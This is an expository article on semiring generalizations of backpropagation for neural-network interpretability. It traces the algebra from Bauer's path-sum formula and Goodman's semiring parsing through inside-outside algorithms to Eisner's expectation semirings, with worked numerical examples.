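# Semiring generalizations of backpropagation for interpreting neural networks

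## How the ordinary gradient adds up paths

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks. A gradient is the list of derivatives of one output number, such as a training loss or the score of a predicted word, with respect to the numbers used to compute it. Training consists largely of computing gradients and using them to adjust the network's weights. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a trained network produces its outputs, also relies on gradients.

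A semiring generalization of backpropagation keeps the order of the algorithm's steps but replaces addition and multiplication with another pair of operations. The result summarizes the input's influence on the output differently, for instance by giving the strongest single path between them. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues developed this for neural networks in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023), using algebra from earlier research on parsing sentences.

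The gradient gives the best linear approximation to the network near the current input. The larger a coordinate's absolute value, the more a small change in that input feature should change the output, and a value near zero means the output should barely change. Explanations such as saliency maps rank or display the input features by these absolute values. The approximation holds only near that input, and Du and colleagues acknowledge a continuing dispute over how reliable such explanations are.

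### Graphs, local derivatives and Bauer's formula

A program that evaluates a neural network is a long sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, that have simple closed-form derivatives. Its computation graph has one node for each value and an edge from $u$ to $v$ wherever $u$ is a direct argument of the operation that yields $v$. The graph is directed, and it has no cycles because no value depends on itself. It differs from the usual drawing of a neural network. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the input nodes of the graph used for training are the network's weights, and many architectures can be computed in several ways, each with its own graph.

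The local derivative of an edge $u \to v$ is $\partial v/\partial u$, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ with the other direct arguments of $v$ held fixed. The gradient graph is the computation graph with each edge labeled by its local derivative. (This is often called the "linearized computational graph" in the literature on automatic differentiation.) The path weight is the product of the local derivatives along a path.

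Du and colleagues illustrate these definitions with the function $f(s,t) = e^s + (s-t)\,t$, written here with different letters. A program for it computes $p = e^s$, $q = s - t$, $r = qt$ and $f = p + r$. The input $t$ feeds both the subtraction and the product, so two paths lead from $t$ to $f$. The path $t \to q \to r \to f$ has local derivatives $-1$, $t$ and $1$, which gives it a weight of $-t$. The path $t \to r \to f$ has local derivatives $q$ and $1$, which gives it a weight of $s - t$. The weights add up to $s - 2t$, the derivative given by the textbook rules. Because the local derivatives that label the edges depend on $s$ and $t$, a gradient graph is specific to one input. At $s = 2$, $t = 1$ the two weights are $-1$ and $1$, so the derivative is zero even though neither path has weight zero.

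Friedrich Bauer showed in 1974, in an article on computational graphs and rounding error, that the derivative is always such a sum. In the notation of Bentert, Crane and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete*, lightly adapted, his formula for an input $x$ and an output $y$ reads

$$\frac{dy}{dx} \;=\; \sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,y)} \;\; \prod_{(u,v) \in P} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u},$$

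where $\mathcal{P}(x,y)$ is the set of all directed paths from $x$ to $y$.

McGreivy (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics*, derives the formula from the chain rule. Let $y = D(C(B(A(x))))$, where the intermediate results $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ coordinates. The chain rule multiplies the matrices of partial derivatives of the four functions. Written out in full, with the factors in the order in which a path meets them and with $i$, $j$ and $k$ running over the coordinates of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the matrix product is

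$$\frac{dy}{dx} \;=\; \sum_{i,\,j,\,k} \;\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial b_j}{\partial a_i} \cdot \frac{\partial c_k}{\partial b_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_k}.$$

Each term corresponds to one coordinate of $a$, one of $b$ and one of $c$. These three coordinates define a path through the graph, and there are $d_1 d_2 d_3$ such paths.

### The two-stage example

A program small enough to check by hand shows what the sum can leave out. It takes one number $x$ and computes

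$$a = 2x,\quad b = -3x,\quad c = a + b,\quad d = c,\quad e = -2c,\quad y = d + e.$$

The value $x$ splits into two branches that are added to give $c$, and $c$ splits into two branches that are added to give $y$. The edges out of $x$ have local derivatives $2$ and $-3$, the edges out of $c$ have $1$ and $-2$, and the four edges into the additions each have $1$. Four paths lead from $x$ to $y$.

| Path | Product of local derivatives | Path weight |
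|---|---|---|
| x → a → c → d → y | 2 · 1 · 1 · 1 | 2 |
| x → a → c → e → y | 2 · 1 · (−2) · 1 | −4 |
| x → b → c → d → y | (−3) · 1 · 1 · 1 | −3 |
| x → b → c → e → y | (−3) · 1 · (−2) · 1 | 6 |

Bauer's formula gives a gradient of $2 - 4 - 3 + 6 = 1$. This is correct because $c = -x$ and $y = -c$, so the program simplifies to $y = x$.

The total absolute path weight, $Z$, is the sum of the absolute values of the path weights. Here $Z = 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 15$. The positive paths contribute 8 and the negative ones 7, so 14 of the 15 units cancel, leaving a gradient of 1. Changing $x$ slightly and observing $y$ doesn't reveal this cancellation, because $y$ changes by the same amount as $x$. The cancellation matters when someone intervenes on the program's intermediate values. Fixing $b$ at zero gives $y = -2x$ and fixing $a$ at zero gives $y = 3x$, neither of which can be predicted from the gradient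 alone.

The gradient is a total over all paths, so it does not show whether a few paths dominate the rest. Du and colleagues start from this shortcoming. There are too many paths to list and examine one by one. Adding a third stage of the same shape to the example would double the paths to eight but add only four edges. In general, $k$ stages have $4k$ edges and $2^k$ paths, so a chain of 50 stages has 200 edges and about $10^{15}$ paths.

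The number of paths grows even faster in layered networks, because each layer gives a path more than two ways to continue. McGreivy says that the number of paths in a graph of width $d$ and depth $p$ grows like $d^p$. A network with ten fully connected hidden layers of 100 units each has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ paths from one input to one output, but only roughly 90,000 edges, counting each connection as one edge. At a billion paths per second, a machine would need about 3,000 years to evaluate them all.

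The same growth appears in symbolic differentiation, the manipulation of formulas taught at school. Substituting the intermediate values of the two-stage example into its last line gives $y = (2x - 3x) - 2(2x - 3x)$, in which $x$ occurs four times, once for each path. Longer programs produce enormous formulas this way. *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation* (2019) attributes this "expression swell" to copying out every shared part of the graph, which turns it into a tree, and not to differentiation itself.

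### The backward pass

Backpropagation computes Bauer's sum without listing the paths. Several researchers invented it independently, according to the survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), which treats it as essentially the same as reverse-mode automatic differentiation. A forward pass first runs the program and stores every node's value, because the local derivatives depend on these values. The backward pass then takes five lines.

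```
1   for every node v:   B[v] ← 0
2   B[y] ← 1
3   for every node v, from the output back to the inputs:
4       for every node u that feeds directly into v:
5           B[u] ← B[u] + (∂v/∂u) × B[v]
```

$B[v]$ is a running total for node $v$ that ends up as the derivative of $y$ with respect to $v$. Line 1 sets all the totals to zero. Line 2 sets $B[y]$ to 1, the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself. Line 3 visits each node only after all the nodes it feeds, so its total is already final. For each incoming edge, lines 4 and 5 then multiply that total by the edge's local derivative and add the result to the total of the node at the other end.

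In the two-stage example, $B[y] = 1$ and both edges into $y$ have local derivative 1, so $B[d] = B[e] = 1$. Node $c$ receives $-2 \times 1 = -2$ from $e$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$ from $d$, so $B[c] = -1$. The edges from $a$ and $b$ into $c$ also have local derivative 1, so $B[a] = B[b] = -1$. Node $x$ receives $(-3) \times (-1) = 3$ from $b$ and $2 \times (-1) = -2$ from $a$, so $B[x] = 1$. Line 5 has run eight times, once for each edge.

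Why is this the same number as the sum over four paths? Suppose that $B[v]$ already equals the sum of the weights $w(P)$ of all paths $P$ from $v$ to $y$, for every node $v$ that $u$ feeds. Any path from $u$ to $y$ starts with an edge $u \to v$ and then continues along one of those paths. The sum over all paths from $u$ is therefore

$$\sum_{v}\;\sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}(v,y)} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\, w(P) \;=\; \sum_{v} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u} \Bigg(\sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}(v,y)} w(P)\Bigg) \;=\; \sum_{v} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\, B[v],$$

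and the last expression is what line 5 accumulates. The claim holds at $y$, where the only path is the empty one with weight 1, and so it holds at every node further back.

All the saving comes from the first equals sign, which is the distributive law, $k \times l + k \times m = k \times (l + m)$. The law lets the algorithm add up all the routes from $v$ to the output before it multiplies by the local derivative, instead of multiplying for each route separately. In the example, the algorithm adds the weights of the two routes out of $c$, 1 and −2, and uses only their sum, −1, as it continues back to $x$. The sum of four products becomes a product of two sums, $(2 - 3)(1 - 2) = 1$. This saves little with two stages, but a chain of ten stages has 1,024 paths of 20 edges each, so evaluating every path separately takes 19,456 multiplications, while the backward pass takes 40. The backward pass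 takes a number of steps proportional to the number of edges, written $O(|E|)$.

This technique is called dynamic programming. It solves each overlapping subproblem once and stores the answer for reuse. It works just as well for computing $Z$, because the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values. Running the same five lines with the absolute value of each local derivative gives $(2 + 3)(1 + 2) = 15$.

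Forward mode, the other common way to exploit the law, carries totals from an input towards the outputs. It needs one pass per input, whereas reverse mode needs one pass per output. In McGreivy's example, $\sin(e^{x_1} x_2) + x_1^2/x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 4$, a single backward pass yields both derivatives, −7.421 and −2.355, while forward mode has to run twice. Reverse mode is therefore much faster for a network with millions of weights and one loss, but it uses more memory because it must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass.

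More generally, one can remove the inner nodes of the gradient graph in any order. Removing a node connects each of its predecessors to each of its successors. The label of each new edge is the product of the two old labels, plus the label of any edge already there. Bentert and colleagues count the multiplications for each removal as the number of incoming edges times the number of outgoing edges. In the two-stage example, removing $a$, $b$, $d$, $e$ and then $c$ takes 5 multiplications. Starting with $c$ takes 10, because that creates an edge for every combination of branches. Both orders end with one edge from $x$ to $y$ labelled 1. Bentert and colleagues prove that finding the order with the fewest multiplications is NP-complete in general, so a fast method for it probably does not exist. This is not a problem when there is a single output, because the backward pass is already linear in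 the number of edges.

### Semirings and the generalized backward pass

The argument for the backward pass used very few facts about numbers. It never subtracted or divided, and it would work equally well for any objects that one can "add" and "multiply" under the same few laws. Algebra has a name for such a system. A semiring is a set $K$ with two operations, $\oplus$ and $\otimes$, and two special elements, $\bar{0}$ and $\bar{1}$, such that for all $k$, $l$ and $m$ in $K$:

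- $(k \oplus l) \oplus m = k \oplus (l \oplus m)$, $\;k \oplus l = l \oplus k$, and $k \oplus \bar{0} = k$;
- $(k \otimes l) \otimes m = k \otimes (l \otimes m)$, and $k \otimes \bar{1} = \bar{1} \otimes k = k$;
- $k \otimes (l \oplus m) = (k \otimes l) \oplus (k \otimes m)$, and $(k \oplus l) \otimes m = (k \otimes m) \oplus (l \otimes m)$;
- $k \otimes \bar{0} = \bar{0} \otimes k = \bar{0}$.

The algorithm uses each of these laws. The first line lets it add contributions to a node in any order, starting from a value that doesn't affect the sum. The second makes the weight of a path independent of how its factors are grouped, and provides the weight of the empty path at the output. The third is the distributive law; the backward pass needs its first half and forward mode needs its second. A program may also compute values that never reach $y$. Their totals stay at $\bar{0}$, and the last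 line ensures that these totals contribute nothing when the algorithm passes them back.

The real numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication satisfy all of these requirements and form the sum-product semiring. The non-negative numbers also form a semiring under the same operations. Positive path weights can never cancel there, which is why $Z$ includes contributions that cancel in the gradient. A pair of operations chosen at random will usually not satisfy the requirements. For example, if multiplication is used for $\oplus$ and addition for $\otimes$, the distributive law would require $1 + (2 \times 3) = 7$ to equal $(1 + 2) \times (1 + 3) = 12$. The five lines would still run with this pair, but their output would generally not be a combination of path weights.

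For a true semiring Du and colleagues define the generalized quantity by rewriting Bauer's formula with the operations left open,

$$\bigoplus_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,y)} \;\; \bigotimes_{(u,v) \in P} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u},$$

and compute it with the same backward pass:

```
1   for every node v:   B[v] ← zero of the semiring
2   B[y] ← one of the semiring
3   for every node v, from the output back to the inputs:
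4       for every node u that feeds directly into v:
5           B[u] ← B[u] ⊕ ( (∂v/∂u) ⊗ B[v] )
```

The local derivative is written to the left of $B[v]$ to keep the factors in the order of the path, since the definition does not require $\otimes$ to be commutative. The algorithm still visits each edge once, so its running time is linear in the number of edges if each $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ takes constant time.

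Changing the semiring changes only how the backward pass combines the edge labels. The forward pass still evaluates the network with ordinary arithmetic, and calculus still supplies the ordinary local derivatives. In the two-stage example, $c$ is still $-x$, $y$ is still $x$, and the edge labels are still 2, −3, 1, −2 and the four ones. If the semiring's elements are not plain numbers, each label must first be translated into one of those elements, a step called lifting. The max-product semiring replaces addition with maximum, so the backward pass computes the highest path weight. A semiring of number pairs leads to the path entropy, which measures how evenly the absolute weight spreads over the paths.

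A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and each coordinate is a separate node with its own $B$. Du and colleagues combine these values with $\oplus$ into one aggregated derivative for the token. This is equivalent to adding a node to the gradient graph, with an edge labelled $\bar{1}$ to every coordinate, and reading the result at that node. In the sum-product semiring, the aggregate is the sum of the coordinates' derivatives, so positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as paths can.

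## Semiring parsing: one algorithm, many quantities (1963–1999)

The practice of running one algorithm with interchangeable operations comes from research on parsing. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Many sentences have several possible structures, and the number can grow exponentially with sentence length. These structures share most of their parts, so a parser can avoid listing them all, much as backpropagation avoids listing paths.

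### Grammars and derivations

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building sentences. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols or words. For example, a rule may replace "noun phrase" with "article" followed by "noun". A derivation begins with a start symbol, $S$, and applies rules until only words are left. A parse tree is a diagram of a derivation, with $S$ at the top and the words at the bottom.

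A probabilistic grammar gives each rule a probability. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over all its derivations. This sum has the same form as Bauer's formula, with derivations in place of paths and rule probabilities in place of local derivatives.

As an example, Goodman, in *Semiring Parsing* (1999), uses a grammar with three rules:

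$$S \to X\,X \;\;(1.0), \qquad X \to X\,X \;\;(0.2), \qquad X \to x \;\;(0.8).$$

To produce the string xxx, $S$ first becomes two $X$s. One of them then splits into two, and each of the three resulting $X$s becomes an x. Either the left or the right $X$ can split, so there are two derivations. Both use the same rules the same number of times, so each has a probability of $1.0 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^3 = 0.1024$, and the string's probability is their sum, 0.2048. Longer strings have far more derivations, and a string of 20 x's has 1,767,263,190 under the same three rules.

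### One algorithm, seven semirings

The CKY algorithm finds out whether a grammar generates a given sentence. It requires every rule to produce either two symbols or a single word. The algorithm fills in a table, the chart, with one entry for each symbol and each stretch of consecutive words. The entry is TRUE if the symbol can produce exactly those words. The inside algorithm, which Baker published in 1979, computes the probability of the sentence instead. Goodman pointed out how little separates the two: the inside algorithm has addition where CKY has "or", multiplication where CKY has "and", and the rule's probability where CKY has TRUE. With the operations left open, both become:

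```
1   for every chart entry:   V[entry] ← zero of the semiring
2   for every word position i and every rule A → (word i):
3       V[A, i, i] ← R(A → word i)
4   for every stretch of words i to k, from shortest to longest:
5       for every split into i to j and j+1 to k, and every rule A → C D:
6           V[A, i, k] ← V[A, i, k] ⊕ ( R(A → C D) ⊗ V[C, i, j] ⊗ V[D, j+1, k] )
7   return V[S, 1, n]
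```

$R$ is the value the semiring assigns to a rule, so it corresponds to lifting. Lines 2 and 3 handle single words. Lines 4 to 6 build each longer stretch from two shorter ones, whose values are already final.

Let $X_{12}$ stand for an $X$ that covers the first two letters of xxx, and so on. With ordinary addition and multiplication, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each get the value 0.8, and $X_{12}$ and $X_{23}$ each get $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. The parser can build $S_{123}$ from $X_1$ and $X_{23}$ or from $X_{12}$ and $X_3$. Each option contributes $1.0 \times 0.8 \times 0.128 = 0.1024$, and line 6 adds them to give 0.2048. If $\oplus$ is the maximum, the result is 0.1024, the probability of the best derivation. If $\oplus$ is addition again but every rule has the value 1, the result is 2, the number of derivations.

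Goodman's table contains seven semirings, given here with their values for xxx.

| Semiring | Elements | ⊕ | ⊗ | Zero | One | Value of xxx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | TRUE and FALSE | or | and | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| Inside | real numbers from 0 to ∞ | + | × | 0 | 1 | 0.2048 |
| Viterbi | real numbers from 0 to 1 | max | × | 0 | 1 | 0.1024 |
| Counting | whole numbers from 0 to ∞ | + | × | 0 | 1 | 2 |
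| Derivation forest | sets of derivations | union | join every pair end to end | empty set | set holding only the empty derivation | both derivations |
| Viterbi-derivation | a probability with a set of derivations | keep the more probable; unite the sets in a tie | multiply probabilities, join derivations | 0 with the empty set | 1 with the empty derivation | 0.1024 with both derivations |
| Viterbi-n-best | up to *n* derivations with their probabilities | merge, keep the best *n* | combine every pair, keep the best *n* | empty list | the empty derivation with probability 1 | both derivations at 0.1024 each, if *n* ≥ 2 |

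The Viterbi semiring uses only the numbers from 0 to 1, because the maximum and product of two such numbers are also between 0 and 1. The inside semiring adds instead of taking the maximum, and sums can exceed 1, so its range extends to infinity. Neither semiring includes negative numbers. If the Viterbi semiring did, multiplication would no longer distribute over the maximum. The same problem arises when the weights are derivatives, which can be negative.

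The last three semirings keep the derivations themselves. A practical parser usually picks one of two tied derivations arbitrarily, but Goodman's Viterbi-derivation semiring keeps both because an arbitrary choice would make $\oplus$ non-associative. The full derivation forest can be exponentially large when written out, so Goodman's implementation stores it with pointers to shared parts, which lets union and concatenation take constant time.

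The n-best semiring, also called k-best or top-k, generalizes the maximum to a ranked list. It can safely discard everything below rank *n* at each step, because if a partial derivation has *n* better alternatives for the same symbol and words, substituting any of them gives a complete derivation that is at least as good. The table shows the form Goodman describes for practical use. Goodman's thesis *Parsing Inside-Out* (1998) gives a fuller definition that also covers ties and infinite sums.

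The same substitution works for parsers much more complicated than CKY. Goodman describes a parser by inference rules, such as "if $A \to C\,D$ is a rule, $C$ covers words $i$ to $j$ and $D$ covers words $j+1$ to $k$, then $A$ covers words $i$ to $k$". He calls the statements that these rules connect items. A general-purpose program sorts the items so that each comes after those it depends on, then combines their values with the chosen operations. Goodman proves that the result is correct in every semiring he considers if each derivation in the grammar corresponds to exactly one derivation by the inference rules, with the same grammar rules in the same order. (The order doesn't matter if $\otimes$ is commutative.)

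A parser that works in the Boolean semiring can fail this test by deriving the same structure twice. Recognition is unaffected, since "TRUE or TRUE" is still TRUE, but the string's computed probability and derivation count are too high. The backward pass meets the corresponding requirement because it counts each path exactly once.

Grammars can also contain loops, which computation graphs cannot. Suppose that $A$ becomes either $A$ again or the word a, each with probability 0.5. The word then has infinitely many derivations from $A$, one for each number of times around the loop. Their total probability is $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$, the best has probability 0.5, and the count is infinite. Goodman therefore requires semirings in which infinite sums are well defined, and uses a different method to evaluate the sums in each semiring. For the Viterbi semiring, loops can be ignored, since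 another trip around a loop never raises a derivation's probability. The inside semiring requires solving a system of equations, which can sometimes be solved only approximately.

Goodman presents his work as a synthesis and credits the algebra to earlier authors. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger discovered the relationship between grammars and semirings in 1963. In 1973 Teitelbaum showed that the CKY algorithm works with any semiring, and hoped that knowing the general theory would "minimize further piecemeal rediscovery". Goodman observed that researchers were still rediscovering many of the techniques 25 years later. His own additions include the common description of parsers and a general formula for what he calls reverse values.

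### Inside and outside values

In the inside semiring, the algorithm stores each item's inside value, which is the total probability of all the ways the item's symbol can produce the words it covers. The item's outside value is the total probability of all the ways $S$ can produce the rest of the sentence with that symbol in place of those words.

Goodman's thesis illustrates the difference with the sentence "Stuart loves his thesis". Suppose one verb in ten is "loves" and one noun in a hundred is "loves", so the inside probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose also that a sentence of the form "Stuart (verb) his thesis" has probability 0.001 and one of the form "Stuart (noun) his thesis" has probability 0.0001. These are the outside probabilities. Multiplying inside by outside gives 0.0001 for the verb and 0.000001 for the noun. The sentence therefore has a total probability of 0.000101, and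 the probability that "loves" is a verb in it is about 99%.

These products are useful for learning a grammar from text. Adding up the probabilities that a sentence uses a rule at each possible place gives the expected number of times the sentence uses that rule. Baker's method alternates between computing these expected counts for a set of sentences and adjusting the rule probabilities to match them.

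Changing the semiring in the inside algorithm cannot produce outside values, because the calculation itself is different. An item's outside value depends on the larger items that contain it, so the algorithm has to go from the longest stretch of words to the shortest. It also needs the inside values as input. For each way of building $A$ from $C$ and $D$, it makes two updates, where $W$ denotes the outside value:

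$$W[C] \leftarrow W[C] \oplus \big(W[A] \otimes R(A \to C\,D) \otimes V[D]\big),$$
$$W[D] \leftarrow W[D] \oplus \big(W[A] \otimes R(A \to C\,D) \otimes V[C]\big).$$

All the outside values start at $\bar{0}$ except that of the complete sentence, which starts at $\bar{1}$. In the xxx example, $W[S_{123}] = 1$. This gives $W[X_{12}] = 1 \times 1.0 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and the same for $X_{23}$. $X_1$ occurs in two larger items, so its outside value is the sum of $1 \times 1.0 \times 0.128 = 0.128$ from $S_{123}$ and $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$ from $X_{12}$, which is 0.256. Multiplying this by its inside value, 0.8, gives 0.2048, the probability of the whole string, because both derivations use $X_1$. The product for $X_{12}$ is $0.128 \times 0.8 = 0.1024$, the probability of the one derivation that uses it.

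Goodman derives the outside step automatically from the same inference rules that define the inside step. This was perhaps his paper's most useful practical result, since outside formulas for complicated parsers are hard to derive by hand. His reverse values extend the idea to other semirings. In the Viterbi semiring, for instance, combining an item's inside value with its reverse value gives the probability of the best derivation that contains the item.

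### Outside values are derivatives

The two updates for $W$ are an instance of backpropagation. *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop* (Eisner, 2016) shows this by treating the inside algorithm like any other program. With ordinary arithmetic, line 6 adds $R(A \to C\,D) \times V[C] \times V[D]$ to $V[A]$, so it contributes $R(A \to C\,D) \times V[D]$ to the local derivative of $V[A]$ with respect to $V[C]$. The backward pass multiplies this contribution by the running total for $A$ and adds the result to the running total for $C$. This is the first update, so the outside value of an item is the derivative of the string's probability with respect to the item's inside value. In the example, raising $V[X_1]$ by 0.01 while keeping the rule probabilities fixed would raise the string's probability by 0.00256.

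The rule probabilities are inputs to this program, so the same pass also yields the expected counts. If $p$ is the probability of the sentence and $r$ the probability of a rule, the expected number of uses is

$$\frac{r}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial r} \;=\; \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \log r}.$$

If the three rules listed above have probabilities $s$, $t$ and $u$, in that order, the probability of xxx is $2stu^3$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $6stu^2 = 0.768$. Multiplying this by $u$ and dividing by the probability of the string gives $0.768 \times 0.8 / 0.2048 = 3$, which matches the three times that every derivation of the string applies $X \to x$.

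Eisner argues from this equivalence that an outside algorithm asymptotically slower than its inside algorithm is a warning sign, unless its designer deliberately traded speed for memory. Automatic differentiation would produce a backward computation at most twice the size of the original, assuming each operation takes two arguments. He mentions a published method for one kind of grammar that took time proportional to $n^5$ for a sentence of $n$ words, although its inside algorithm took only $n^3$. Computational linguists, he writes, had been backpropagating "for a long time without realizing it". Baker's paper appeared seven years before Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation for training neural networks.

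A hidden Markov model assigns a hidden state, such as a part of speech, to each word. Eisner treats it as a grammar whose parse trees all branch in the same direction, so only the sequence of states can vary. A derivation is then a path through a graph of possible states, and the inside and outside passes reduce to the two halves of the forward-backward algorithm, which add up the weights of partial paths from either end.

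Goodman uses the chosen semiring in both passes when computing reverse values, so the inside values that multiply $W[A]$ also change with the semiring. Generalized backpropagation for neural networks, by contrast, keeps ordinary arithmetic in the forward pass, because changing the operations there would make the network compute a different function.

### When the outside pass is efficient

Goodman's formula for reverse values requires a commutative $\otimes$, because it takes an item's value out of the middle of a product and multiplies it back in at the end. It therefore fails for the derivation semirings, where $\otimes$ joins lists of rules whose order matters. Goodman's thesis handles non-commutative semirings by storing pairs of left and right contexts, but according to *Efficient Outside Computation* (Gildea, 2020), the number of these pairs can grow exponentially.

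Gildea replaces the outside value with a function that takes an item's inside value and returns the total weight of all derivations containing the item. In any semiring, this function has the form

$$F(v) \;=\; \bigoplus_{p}\; a_p \otimes v \otimes b_p,$$

where $p$ ranges over the ways of connecting the item to the complete sentence, and $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the left and right contexts. The difficulty is to store this function without storing every term. Gildea counts an outside computation as efficient if it finds the total weights for all items in time linear in the number of instantiated rules, when each operation takes constant time. Rerunning the inside algorithm separately for each stretch of words would not qualify, as it takes time proportional to $n^5$ for CKY.

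If $\otimes$ is commutative, the products $a_p \otimes b_p$ can be added up in advance, so the function reduces to multiplication by a single value. Commutative semirings include the inside, Viterbi and counting semirings, those for n-best lists of probabilities without the derivations, and the later expectation semirings.

Commutativity is not necessary. Gildea calls a semiring extremal if $k \oplus l$ is always either $k$ or $l$, as with a maximum. In such a semiring, the same context is selected whatever value fills the gap, so the algorithm can store only that context's left and right parts. The Viterbi-derivation semiring is extremal if a fixed rule breaks ties. Gildea's other condition applies to sums of linear functions. Multiplication of $d \times d$ matrices is not commutative, and in general no single matrix product can represent $F$. But $F$ is linear, so $d^4$ coefficients are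 enough to store it, however many derivations there are.

These conditions are sufficient, and Gildea leaves open whether every semiring permits an efficient outside pass. He gives a case outside the semiring framework that has no known efficient method. It takes the minimum over derivations but lets rules combine weights by more general increasing functions, so the function $F$ may consist of exponentially many straight pieces. Since matrices of different sizes can also fall outside that framework and still allow a fast outside pass, Gildea concludes that semirings are not the best way to characterize when inside-outside computation is possible.

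### From parse trees to paths in a graph

A gradient graph avoids this difficulty because its derivations are paths. A path through a node $v$ has only a part before $v$ and a part after it, whereas a parse tree can have material on both sides of an item. In any semiring, commutative or not, the total over all paths through $v$ is therefore $F[v] \otimes B[v]$, where $F[v]$ now denotes the total from the input to $v$ and $B[v]$ the total from $v$ to the output. In the two-stage example, $F[a] = 2$ and $B[a] = -1$, so the product is $-2$. This equals the sum of the weights of the two paths through $a$, which are $2$ and $-4$.

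Mohri developed the theory for graphs in *Semiring Frameworks and Algorithms for Shortest-Distance Problems* (2002), and Du and colleagues cite his work for their neural-network version. The classical shortest-path problem adds the edge lengths along each path and takes the minimum over all paths. These two operations form the tropical semiring. Finding the most probable path is the same problem, because taking negative logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. Mohri allows any semiring and defines the "shortest distance" between two nodes as the $\oplus$-sum of the weights of all paths between them.

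This distance may not equal the weight of any path. In the sum-product semiring, the distance from $x$ to $y$ in the two-stage example is the gradient, which is 1, but none of the four paths has that weight. Mohri therefore uses the term "shortest distance" instead of "shortest path" for the general problem.

Most of Mohri's paper concerns graphs with cycles, where a path can go around a cycle any number of times. His main algorithm requires that, beyond some fixed number of trips, further trips no longer change the sum. Shortest-path problems meet this condition if no cycle has negative length, and the standard Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra algorithms are special cases. Ordinary addition and multiplication do not meet it in general. For acyclic graphs, however, Mohri proves that the method works with any semiring and takes time

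$$O\big(|Q| + (T_\oplus + T_\otimes)\,|E|\big),$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of nodes and $T_\oplus$ and $T_\otimes$ are the times for one $\oplus$ and one $\otimes$. The algorithm visits the nodes in topological order, starting from the source. Starting from the output and following the edges in reverse gives the generalized backward pass.

The explicit operation times matter when the semiring's elements are larger than single numbers. For example, *n*-best lists take longer to merge as *n* grows, even though the number of merges stays the same. With $n = 2$ and the absolute values of the local derivatives in the two-stage example, the backward pass starts with the list (1) at $y$ and passes it unchanged to $d$ and $e$. Node $c$ receives 1 from $d$ and 2 from $e$, so its list is (2, 1), and $a$ and $b$ have the same list. The edge from $x$ to $a$ turns this list into (4, 2), and the edge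 from $x$ to $b$ turns it into (6, 3). Merging these two lists and keeping the two largest values gives (6, 4), the two largest absolute path weights between $x$ and $y$.

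## Expectation semirings: averages and entropy in one pass (2002–2009)

Goodman's semirings return totals, maxima, counts and lists. Training a probabilistic model usually requires averages, such as the expected rule counts that the inside-outside algorithm computes in two passes. An expectation semiring computes these averages in one pass by attaching a second number to every weight.

### Training transducers

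A finite-state transducer is a graph that turns one string into another. Each edge reads an input symbol, writes an output symbol (either can be empty) and has a probability. A path from the start state to a final state reads a whole input string and writes a whole output string, and its probability is the product of its edges' probabilities. Many paths can link the same two strings, and training data normally contain only the strings.

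The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm handles the missing paths. Baker's method for grammars is an instance of it. In the simplest case, EM trains a transducer by computing each edge's expected count over all paths that fit the data, then making the edge's new probability proportional to that count. The forward-backward algorithm already computed such counts for hidden Markov models.

Jason Eisner wanted to train transducers that experts assemble from smaller ones. One of his examples composes a transducer from English sounds to Japanese sounds with others, feeding the output of each into the next, to form a system that writes English words in Japanese script. An edge of the combined machine typically represents a pair of original edges and has the product of their probabilities, so a single original probability can affect many combined edges. Simplifying the combined machine spreads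 it further. EM requires expected counts for the original edges, and the counts for the combined edges don't directly give them.

Eisner's solution was to store the missing information in the weights. He presented it at a workshop in 2001, in *Expectation Semirings*, and published it in *Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Finite-State Transducers* (2002).

### The pairs and their laws

The elements of the expectation semiring are pairs $(p, r)$, with the operations

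$$(p_1, r_1) \oplus (p_2, r_2) = (p_1 + p_2,\; r_1 + r_2),$$
$$(p_1, r_1) \otimes (p_2, r_2) = (p_1 p_2,\; p_1 r_2 + p_2 r_1),$$

and $\bar{0} = (0, 0)$, $\bar{1} = (1, 0)$. The first number behaves exactly as in the sum-product semiring. For the distributive law, adding the last two pairs before multiplying gives

$$(p_1, r_1) \otimes (p_2 + p_3,\; r_2 + r_3) = \big(p_1 p_2 + p_1 p_3,\;\; p_1 r_2 + p_1 r_3 + p_2 r_1 + p_3 r_1\big),$$

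and the right-hand side is also the sum of $(p_1, r_1) \otimes (p_2, r_2)$ and $(p_1, r_1) \otimes (p_3, r_3)$. Since $\otimes$ is commutative, the other half of the law follows. Grouping doesn't matter either, because any grouping of three factors gives $p_1p_2p_3$ and $r_1p_2p_3 + p_1r_2p_3 + p_1p_2r_3$. The remaining laws are immediate.

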